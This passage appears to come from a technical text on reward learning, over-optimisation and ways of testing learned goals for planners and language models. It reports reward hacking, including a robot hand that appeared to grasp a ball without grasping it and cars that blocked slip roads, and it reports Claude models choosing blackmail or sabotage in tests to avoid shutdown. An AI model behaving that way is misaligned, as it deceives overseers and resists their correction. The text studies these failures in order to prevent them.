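The planner samples plans independently and carries out the one with the highest score. If one plan in 1,000 is overrated, the chance of sampling at least one overrated plan is $1-0.999^{700}$, or 50%, with 700 plans and 78% with 1,500. Noel and colleagues used these two sample sizes for their mountain car agents, with 1,500 for the longest planning horizon.

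| Plans sampled | Average learned score of the chosen plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 31 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 700 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 1,500 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

The robot does best with about 31 plans. With 700, it does no better than with one random plan, even though the learned score more than doubles. This is over-optimisation, where the search is so strong that the learned score keeps rising while performance on the intended objective gets worse.

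The mountain car planner averages its 70 best plans, which gives it some protection against a single overrated plan. But overrated plans tend to resemble each other. If a tenth of the 700 plans share the same error, they can fill all 70 places. The agent also replans every 12 simulation steps, so a 200-step run gives it up to 17 chances to find plans that the learned goal overrates.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid is typically more than the item is worth.

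### The measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", scores. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a language model against each proxy.

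They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, just as the robot's planner does above. They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. For best-of-n, this divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so choosing among 700 answers costs 5.6 nats. The gold scores fitted

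$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

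Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and reached higher gold scores. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

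An imperfect score doesn't always produce a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount everywhere, which still ranks every answer correctly. Random noise can also be fairly harmless. If true scores and errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the learned score is real, however hard the planner searches. The fall comes from errors concentrated among the highest scores.

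In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments in small simulated worlds. The paper's explanation is geometric. The behaviours open to an agent form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. If the directions of the learned and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the learned reward's direction at first raises both. When the agent reaches a face, it has to slide along it, which still raises the learned reward but can lower the true one.

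The same pattern appears in recently trained language models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions with rewards from grading checklists. Its true score on a different medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its training score kept rising to 72%. In a version of the experiment on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

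How hard a designer should search also depends on how much feedback the goal was learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\ln M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the permitted divergence. The formula closely fitted their experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true scores. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\ln M$, so it supports only twice the divergence and raises the achievable gain by 41%. A designer who buys a faster computer to search harder therefore can't expect a modest amount of extra feedback to make that search safe.

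Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed and imperfect objective tends to cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent one could rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary reward function. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

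### Low average error, high regret

Low training error does not guarantee low regret, to quote the subtitle of a 2024 paper by Fluri, Lang and colleagues. This is because rare outcomes contribute little to the average error. If outcome $o$ makes up a fraction $D(o)$ of the data and the average error is $\delta$, the error at $o$ can be as large as $\delta/D(o)$. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a worthless outcome makes up no more than a fraction $\delta$ of the data, the learned goal can rate that outcome as perfect without the average error exceeding $\delta$.

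A low enough average error does guarantee a small loss when the data cover every reachable outcome. If each of these outcomes has a frequency of at least $m$ and the average error is at most $\delta$, the errors at all outcomes add up to at most $\delta/m$, so the planner can't lose more than that. With 1,000 equally common outcomes, an average error of 0.001 allows a loss of 1, the largest possible. To guarantee a loss below 0.01, the average error must be below 0.00001.

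In Van Roy's example, a small average error is enough to make the agent stay in the intermediate state. A well-behaved agent passes through that state once in about 102 steps, so a 2-point error there adds only 0.02 to the average error.

Planning with a learned goal can lead to a bad output even when learned and true scores are highly correlated. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, shown in the first four columns below. The correlation is 0.88 over the system's usual outputs, but the worst output, which is also the rarest, has the highest learned score.

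| Output | Share of usual outputs | True quality | Learned score | Guaranteed quality if always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.37 |

The last column comes from applying a theorem of Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. Let $\rho$ be the correlation under the agent's usual behaviour $\pi_0$, and let $J$ and $\hat J$ be the average true and learned rewards, with standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$. Then any new behaviour $\pi$ satisfies

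$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the new behaviour departs from the usual one. It is about 1 for always choosing A and 49 for always choosing C. Usual quality averages 0.74, so the theorem guarantees an improvement from A but not from C.

This suggests penalising the agent for departing from usual behaviour, which is a form of regularisation. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on plausible but flawed rewards, such as average speed for cars that help regulate traffic. With human drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys, but the trained cars blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic could flow freely. The table shows average true reward, where higher is better.

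| Task | Usual behaviour | No penalty | Penalty on changed actions (KL) | Penalty on changed situations and actions ($\chi^2$) | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, in thousands | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing, in thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

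Both penalties prevented the disasters, but penalizing actions alone did not improve insulin dosing. Each slightly smaller dose looked almost normal, but over many doses the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. The results also somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because each one uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer may be unable to measure true reward.

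Regularisation limits the damage from errors in the learned reward but doesn't correct them. If the docking robot used to stop on the plate and on the doorsill equally often, it gets the same penalty for always going to either, so the penalty doesn't favour the good outcome over the overrated one. The usual KL penalty can also fail when very large errors are fairly common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that some behaviours can then earn an arbitrarily high learned reward while being no more useful than the original behaviour. The reward models measured in the paper didn't appear to have such errors, though future ones might.

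### Plotting the goal

The easiest test is to look at the learned goal, so it should come first. Noel and colleagues drew their agents' goals as contour maps over position and velocity, then overlaid the paths the agents took and the paths they predicted. For the docking robot, the designer can colour a floor plan by score, mark every place that appears in the training data, and draw a new map for each position of the plate.

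The learned goal has failed if it peaks somewhere nobody wants the robot to stop, or if the peak stays in the north corner when the plate moves. A peak in an area without training data needs investigating. Some odd shapes are harmless, however. For example, the high scores on the opposite slope might look like a mistake to someone who doesn't know that the mountain car has to back up first.

A plot shows only two dimensions at a time, so it is of little use for camera images. It can also miss narrow peaks. If a map of a room 10 metres wide has 50 by 50 points, the points are 20 centimetres apart, and a doorsill 10 centimetres wide can fall between them.

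### Measuring the distance from a trusted goal

A designer who has a goal they trust, even if only for one simulated room, can measure how far the learned goal is from it. Goals with very different scores can lead to the same behaviour, so subtracting one set of scores from the other doesn't work. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) therefore standardises both reward functions before comparing them.

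Suppose the robot repeatedly chooses among three places to stop and nothing else changes. Standardising a goal then means subtracting the average score from each score and dividing the results by the square root of the sum of their squares. The trusted goal (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.82, −0.41, −0.41), and a learned goal of (0.8, 0, 1) becomes (0.27, −0.80, 0.53). The straight-line distance between the two standardised goals is 1.16, on a scale from 0 for equivalent goals to 2 for opposite ones.

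| Learned scores for plate, corner and doorsill | Distance before standardising | STARC distance | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 5, 5 | 9.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.8, 0, 1 | 1.02 | 1.16 | 0.58 |

The goal in the first row looks furthest from the trusted goal but is equivalent to it. The goal in the last row would send the robot to the doorsill.

Gleave and colleagues proposed an earlier distance, EPIC, in 2020. It is exactly half the STARC distance in this example, but that ratio need not hold when actions change the robot's situation. Both distances ignore potential-based additions. STARC also uses the environment's dynamics, and treats two rewards as equal if they have the same average for every action. Unlike EPIC, STARC guarantees that, within a given environment, the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small. The constants in this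 guarantee depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.10 doesn't mean a loss of 10%.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments. The correlation with actual regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the corresponding STARC distance. But estimates from samples can be far too high. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, compared with 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite one. The designer should therefore also measure the distance from the trusted goal to an equivalent copy with a potential-based term added, which shows how much of the result is noise.

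The designer should compare the trusted goal with the function that the planner will add up. If the planner adds up utilities at every step, that function is the utility model, not the rewards it was learned from. The test cannot detect errors in the trusted goal, and it leaves out the planner's information-seeking term.

### Judging the plans it ranks highest

People can often judge a plan even when they can't write a goal. They should mainly judge the plans that win a full-strength search, because random plans rarely reveal the errors that matter. In the doorsill example, checking 300 random plans would have a 26% chance of exposing the error, while checking the winners of ten separate searches over 700 plans each would have a 99.9% chance.

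*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) warns that comparing average rewards misses errors among the highest scores, which affect optimisation the most. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that accuracy can be misleading if the test examples differ from what the agent produces.

This may explain an apparent conflict between findings about *RewardBench 2*, a standard test of reward models for language. Its 2025 paper reports that scores on the test strongly predict how well a reward model does in best-of-n. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that the same scores poorly predict which reward model produces the best language model through reinforcement learning. Best-of-n chooses among the original model's answers, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing the answers, so the reward model must score increasingly unfamiliar ones.

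The judges should see winning plans mixed with ordinary ones and should not see the scores. One winning plan that ends on the doorsill is enough to fail the goal. If the judges find 300 winners from separate searches all acceptable, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such winners are bad.

Human judges can also make the same mistake every time. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. Views from several angles, or a sensor the learned goal never used, would help catch this. Judges may also miss harm that happens after the plan ends.

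### Changing the world and replanning

For the next test, the designer keeps the learned goal fixed, changes the simulated room and gives the planner an accurate model of the new room. The designer can move the plate, block the aisle with chairs or give the wheels better grip. The most useful changes are those where rival goals would lead to different destinations.

The robot may drive to the empty corner or stop at the chairs. To check whether the learned goal is at fault, the designer can write a correct goal for that one room and give it to the same planner. If the robot still fails, the cause is the search or the world model. The designer can also recompute the STARC distance with the new dynamics, since two goals that were equivalent in the old room may not be equivalent in the new one.

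The test covers only changes that somebody thought of and that the simulator can represent. Combinations of changes need their own runs, because a robot that can handle a moved plate or a blocked aisle separately may still fail when it encounters both at once.

### Searching harder

The last test runs the planner with different numbers of plans, say 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000, and records the learned score and the true success rate for each. If the score keeps rising while success falls, the learned goal is failing. The range should extend beyond the number of plans the robot will use. A hundred runs at each setting are barely enough to detect a drop in success from 90% to 80%, because that drop is only about two standard errors.

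A planner's success rate can also stop improving as its search grows, without falling. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) used learned scores to decide which partial solutions a language model should continue. They counted a problem as solved if any of the finished solutions was right. In one setting, guided search solved over 20 percentage points more problems than unguided sampling when each produced one solution per problem, but about 5 points fewer when each produced 32. In at least 77% of the failures they analysed, the scores had led the search to discard every partial solution that could still have succeeded. The designer should therefore compare the planner with an unguided search of the same size, where practical.

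Khalaf and colleagues offer a way to estimate the best search strength from a set of plans with both learned and true scores. If $r(u)$ is the average true score of plans at percentile $u$ of the learned score, then choosing the best of $n$ plans gives an average true score of

$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

The designer can compute this for any $n$ and choose the $n$ that gives the highest value. For large $n$, nearly all the weight is on the very highest percentiles, so the sample needs many judged plans there.

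Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that $f$ has at most one turning point for any bounded true score. This can't be right in general. Suppose only plans between the 85th and 95th percentiles or above the 99.5th succeed. The success rate is then 46% with 12 plans, 30% with 50 and 92% with 500. A designer who has found one peak should therefore keep measuring up to the strength the robot will use.

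Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for when to stop optimising. It doesn't require true scores, only an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the learned and true rewards after standardising. The optimiser stops when the gain in learned reward per unit of change in behaviour drops below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum. In the distance table, the goal with a STARC distance of 0.10 is 6 degrees from the trusted one, so optimisation can continue until the gain falls to about 10% of its maximum. For the goal that prefers the doorsill, the angle is 71 degrees and the threshold is about 95%, so optimisation stops almost at once. The rule prevented every fall in true reward in their experiments, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than $\theta$, the rule may give no protection.

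### When not to use the goal

A designer should set the limits before seeing any results, and should not plan with the learned goal if any of these is true:

1. A winning plan would cause harm that the designer would not accept even once.
2. At the intended search strength, true success is clearly lower than at a weaker one, or lower than under the robot's existing behaviour.
3. In a changed room, the robot fails with the learned goal but succeeds with a goal written for that room.
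4. The learned goal is no closer to the trusted goal than a random reward is.

If only the second condition fails, and a weaker search does better than the existing behaviour, the designer can limit the planner to that strength and repeat the tests. Otherwise the designer needs to collect new feedback, especially on the plans that the goal overrated, and retrain the goal. Gao and colleagues estimate that collecting feedback in $k$ rounds, instead of all at once, raises the final true score by $\beta d\ln k$, if each round behaves like the first. The designer then needs to test the retrained goal on new plans and in new rooms, because it has learned from the old ones.

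A pass applies only to the search strength and conditions tested. A software update that lets the robot compare 7,000 plans instead of 700 is a reason to test again, even if the goal hasn't changed.

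## Combining a hand-written goal with evidence from reward

A designer whose learned goal fails its tests rarely has to start from nothing, because they usually know a good deal about what they want, even if they can't write all of it down. They can list several possible goals, assign each a probability, and update those probabilities using rewards or ratings. The result is a distribution over goals, whereas a goal prior is a distribution over outcomes.

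### Setting the odds in advance

A designer can give the docking robot's two goals, "be on the plate" and "be in the north corner", different starting probabilities. Suppose the designer has only ever seen the plate in that corner, and so gives the corner a probability of 99% and the plate 1%. If rewards are correct 90% of the time, each reward for docking by the south wall multiplies the odds in favour of the plate by 9. The plate's probability rises to 45% after two such rewards and 88% after three, so correcting the designer's mistake takes a few extra runs.

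Correcting a far worse starting guess takes only a little more evidence. If the plate starts with a probability of one in a million, it becomes the most probable goal after seven rewards. If it starts at zero, it never does, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by the strength of the evidence, so the result stays zero. An agent that treats a hand-written goal as final has this problem, since it gives that goal a probability of 1 and every other goal a probability of 0.

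The designer can guard against an incomplete list of goals by reserving some probability for "none of these". Suppose this entry starts at 1% and predicts rewards of 1 and 0 equally often. If a reward contradicts every listed goal, with a probability of 0.1 under each of them and 0.5 under "none of these", it multiplies the odds of "none of these" by 5. After three such rewards, the probability of "none of these" is 56%. The robot still doesn't know what its goal is, but it has a good reason to stop and ask. This doesn't help if the missing goal predicts the same rewards as a listed one.

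### Treating a written reward as evidence

Most designers write a reward function rather than a list of probabilities. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat this function as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environments they had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward that works well on grass and dirt, the only terrain she expects, but the robot then encounters lava.

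The method has five steps.

1. Take the written reward $\tilde w$ and the training environment that Alice wrote it for.
2. Work out how a robot that follows $\tilde w$ would behave in that environment. Record the average features of its route, $\tilde\phi$, such as the number of squares of each terrain it crosses.
3. For each candidate $w$ for the intended reward, estimate how likely Alice was to write $\tilde w$ if she wanted $w$. The assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour where they test them, so $P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}$. The number $\beta$ expresses how good a designer Alice is.
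4. Multiply by the prior probability of each candidate to get its updated probability.
5. In the new environment, draw a sample of candidates and choose the route that does best under the least favourable of them.

Most of the computation is in the third step. To turn its right-hand side into a probability, the robot must divide by a total over every reward Alice could have written, and each reward requires solving a planning problem. One shortcut is to pretend the robot has watched $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour $\tilde w$ produces, then run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

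The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero. Candidates that disagree only about lava therefore explain Alice's reward equally well, and the robot can't infer her view of lava from its omission. Suppose the robot considers values of −1, 0 and +1 for a lava square equally probable. Its short route crosses one such square, and the extra time on the detour lowers the total reward by 0.4. The average value of the lava square is 0, so a robot that plans with the average value takes the short route. A robot that plans for the least favourable candidate compares −1 with −0.4 and takes the detour.

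Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which route it picks. If the designer defines one of two options as having all-zero features, the robot takes that option unless the other is better under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average features from training worked best, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. They also found it much safer to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole route, probably because a single sampled candidate seldom contains the worst value for every terrain.

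### The lava experiment

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, and the researchers counted how often a robot entered the lava. In the easier versions, the robot had a detector for each terrain, including lava. In the harder versions, it had no lava detector and received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. For these versions, Alice fitted her scores to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, intending +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

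Robots often drove into the lava when they followed the written reward literally. Robots that treated it as evidence reliably avoided the lava when they had detectors, and did nearly as well when Alice's reward was a linear function of the raw numbers. They did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target.

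Another version modelled reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about every square in training, but in the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that reasons about the written reward can't tell which sensor Alice meant to rely on, so it heads for a target that both sensors identify as a target.

The experiment is good evidence that a robot can avoid a hazard its designer forgot, but the conditions were favorable. The rewards were linear, the worlds were small, and the model of Alice allowed only random errors. People's errors in reward design are often systematic, as when the experts graded single moments in Hungry Thirsty. The method also fails if the prior includes no reward close to the intended one. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would express what Alice wanted.

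*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several written rewards. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, without worrying whether it works in the others, and the robot treats them all as evidence about one intended reward. This made the designers' work easier and improved performance. For the docking robot, an engineer could enter the north corner's coordinates for one room and the south wall's for another. Neither entry is right as a general goal, but of the three candidates "corner", "south wall" and "plate", only "plate" explains both.

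Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that an important use of the remaining uncertainty would be asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on their model and states its assumption that the robot knows which rewards the designer was choosing among and which planner and training environment the designer had in mind. An engineer who tests a robot informally for a month may have no record of the environments used.

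### Learning a target from a person's appraisals

A person can also supply the evidence while the robot works. In *Learning Where to Park*, by Ergul, van de Laar and colleagues, a two-wheeled robot has to find a parking spot that only a human observer knows. After each move, the observer sends a 1 if the move brought the robot closer to the spot and a 0 otherwise.

The robot has two linked models. The target model is a Gaussian over possible parking spots, with a standard deviation of 10 in each direction, which the robot updates after every appraisal. If $d$ is the distance to a candidate spot, the model gives a 1 the probability

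$$P(1)=\sigma\big(k\,(d_{\text{before}}-d_{\text{now}})\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $k$ describes how sharply the observer distinguishes distances. The robot learns $k$ too, starting from about 2.7. After a move of one unit, a 1 has a probability of 94% if the spot lies straight ahead and 6% if it lies straight behind, so the appraisal shifts the odds between those two spots by 15 to 1.

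The physical model plans the movements but starts without a goal. At each step, the robot draws a spot at random from the target model, makes it the centre of a narrow Gaussian goal prior over its own position, and plans two steps ahead. Drawing a spot, rather than always using the most probable one, probably keeps the robot moving between plausible places while it is unsure, which gives the observer movements to judge.

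In a typical simulated run with a person giving the appraisals, the robot started 34 cm from the spot, and the centre of its belief came within 2 cm of it after about 60 iterations. The physical robot also corrected its course when somebody turned it by hand on the way. The demonstration was small, and Ergul and colleagues didn't compare the method with others.

The Gaussian gives every point on the floor some probability, but it covers only fixed points. The goal "on the plate, wherever the plate is" isn't a fixed point, so it has a probability of zero. If somebody moved the plate after those 60 appraisals, the robot would park in the old place, and it would take many contrary appraisals to change its estimate of the goal.

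Hearing aids are a more practical case, because the right settings are hard to specify in advance. *A Probabilistic Generative Model for Spectral Speech Enhancement* (2026) explains that a specialist normally chooses them, but that users differ in their hearing loss and sound preferences. It proposes that users signal "like" or "dislike" in daily life with a gesture or a button.

An agent can use those signals to choose the settings. The agent in *A Probabilistic Modeling Approach to Hearing Loss Compensation* (2016) keeps a probability distribution over tuning parameters. When the user signals dislike, it sends the hearing aid different values, and when the user signals approval, it stores the sound and settings as an example of good processing. The agent never stops learning, because the user keeps entering new acoustic surroundings. Podusenko and colleagues introduced AIDA, an active inference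 agent for the same kind of work, in 2021. *Reactive Environments for Active Inference Agents with RxEnvironments.jl* (2024) describes how such an agent can run on the user's phone, since a hearing aid has little computing power or battery. The phone receives the sound and the user's appraisals, and returns proposed settings.

Here, a bad proposal means the user hears a few seconds of unpleasant sound. The same trial-and-error approach would be dangerous for a robot near a staircase, because the person can object only after the robot has moved.

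### Choosing which question to ask

Sixty appraisals were probably more than the parking task needed. Reducing the uncertainty in two coordinates from 10 cm to 2 cm takes about 4.6 bits of information, and a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit. Many of the robot's moves must have prompted answers it could already predict.

The robot can instead choose its questions, such as which two clips of behaviour a person should compare. For each possible question $Q$, the agent computes the expected information gain,

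$$H(y\mid Q)-\mathbb E_\theta\big[H(y\mid Q,\theta)\big].$$

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the answer $y$. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if it knew the person's reward function $\theta$, because people sometimes answer carelessly. The difference is how much the answer would reveal about the reward.

Suppose "plate" and "corner" are equally probable and the person answers correctly 90% of the time.

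| The two clips | Uncertainty about the answer | Due to carelessness | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docked in the north corner; stopped in the aisle | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| Docked by the south wall; in the empty corner | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Two nearly identical dockings | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

An agent that simply asked about whatever it was most unsure of might choose the third question, where the person can only guess.

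Computing the second term requires many plausible reward functions, and producing them takes a lot of computation when each is a neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces this computation by letting the network vary in only 200 directions and keeping a Gaussian distribution over them. After each answer, a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity, updates the Gaussian using only that answer. The agent can then draw 100 reward functions with little computation. The usual alternative is to train several networks separately and retrain them on all the answers so far.

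Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated tasks, including running, maze navigation and twirling a pen, with 60 questions per task. Their method predicted unseen preferences as well as or better than four competing methods. It trained about 5 times faster than a group of five networks and over 40 times faster than a method based on Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow but thorough way of sampling. Of the rules they tried for choosing questions, expected information gain was the only one that did at least as well as random choice with all five methods.

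The 5-fold and 40-fold savings are in computing time, not in the number of questions people answer. Computing time matters when a person is waiting for the next question. Agents trained on the learned rewards behaved about equally well whichever method was used. In the main experiments, a program answered the questions using the task's true reward plus random error. When a crowd of real people answered them, none of the methods predicted preferences well, because the people disagreed and a single Gaussian describes one person's taste.

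### The base model as a prior

Developers of large language models combine a prior with reward on a much larger scale. They start with a base model, which has learned from text to give each possible answer a probability. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of answers with high rewards, while a penalty discourages the model from moving far from the base model. If $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\pi$ the trained one, training maximises

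$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0].$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac1Z\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exponentiated reward as the evidence. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof, which rewrites the objective as $\beta\ln Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$.

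For example, suppose a base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the rarer answer earns 1 more in reward. With $\beta=0.5$, the rarer answer's odds rise by a factor of $e^2$, or 7.4, and its share becomes $0.739/(0.9+0.739)$, or 0.45. The table gives its share for other penalties and starting probabilities.

| $\beta$ | Starts at 0.1 | Starts at 0.001 | Starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
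| 2 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.1 | over 0.99 | 0.96 | 0 |

Here $\beta$ divides the reward, so a smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more influence. This is the opposite of its effect in the conversion from reward to a goal prior, where $\beta$ multiplied the reward.

Without the penalty, the best model would give only the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward were perfect. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and trace repetitive, unvaried text to it. A developer can also rule out answers deliberately. For a model that must never swear, the developer can set the target probability of every answer containing a swear word to 0 and leave the others in their original proportions.

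Unlike the prior of Alice's robot, which was over goals, this prior is over answers, so the penalty doesn't represent uncertainty about the reward itself. The Bayesian description is also little help in choosing $\beta$. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that PPO already limits how far each step moves the model, which may help explain why Gao and colleagues found that an explicit penalty worked no better than stopping early.

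### Written principles in training

A base model's prior comes from whatever people have written, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Developers can change this prior by adding their own text. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on the company's intentions, while acknowledging that the models may not live up to it.

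*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests, for example to avoid being shut down. The main explanation it gives is that almost all the safety training was ordinary chat, so when a model had tools and a task of its own, which the training didn't cover, it fell back on its base model's predictions of what an AI in such a story would do.

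Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and roughly tripling the amount of this data lowered it to about 1%.

In a different set of examples, a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like ones, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of behaviour. A model had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19% instead of 1%.

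In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, none of them about the test scenarios. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim it would survive training that rewards hacking.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration that written text can determine which value a model learns when its training examples fit more than one. They first trained two copies of a small Llama model on different documents about the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same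 conversations expressing those preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The conversations fitted both values, just as the docking rewards fitted both "plate" and "corner", so the difference between the copies came from the documents.

The method also helped in tests like those of Kutasov and colleagues. Training two Qwen models on specification documents before fine-tuning cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on example conversations with written-out reasoning, but no documents, cut it to 48% and 14%. The documents also reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. However, with enough examples that included reasoning, one of the models did about as well without the documents.

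These effects are large, but they come from a narrow set of tests. Writing for another Anthropic team in December, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in particular contexts. Both accounts can be true. Principles with reasons generalised further than bare examples did, but developers still can't predict how far they will generalise in a model's real work.

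### What the combinations cost

| Method | What people supply | What it may block | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward as evidence | A reward function and a record of the environments they had in mind | Anything new, good or bad | Rewards outside the assumed form |
| Appraisals during the task | Dozens of answers while watching | Little, so people must put up with bad trials | For the parking robot, any goal but a fixed point |
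| Chosen comparisons | 60 answers per task in the tests | Nothing directly | Tastes that differ between people |
| Base-model penalty | Ratings to train the reward, and a value for $\beta$ | Good answers that the base model finds unlikely | Answers with a base probability of zero |
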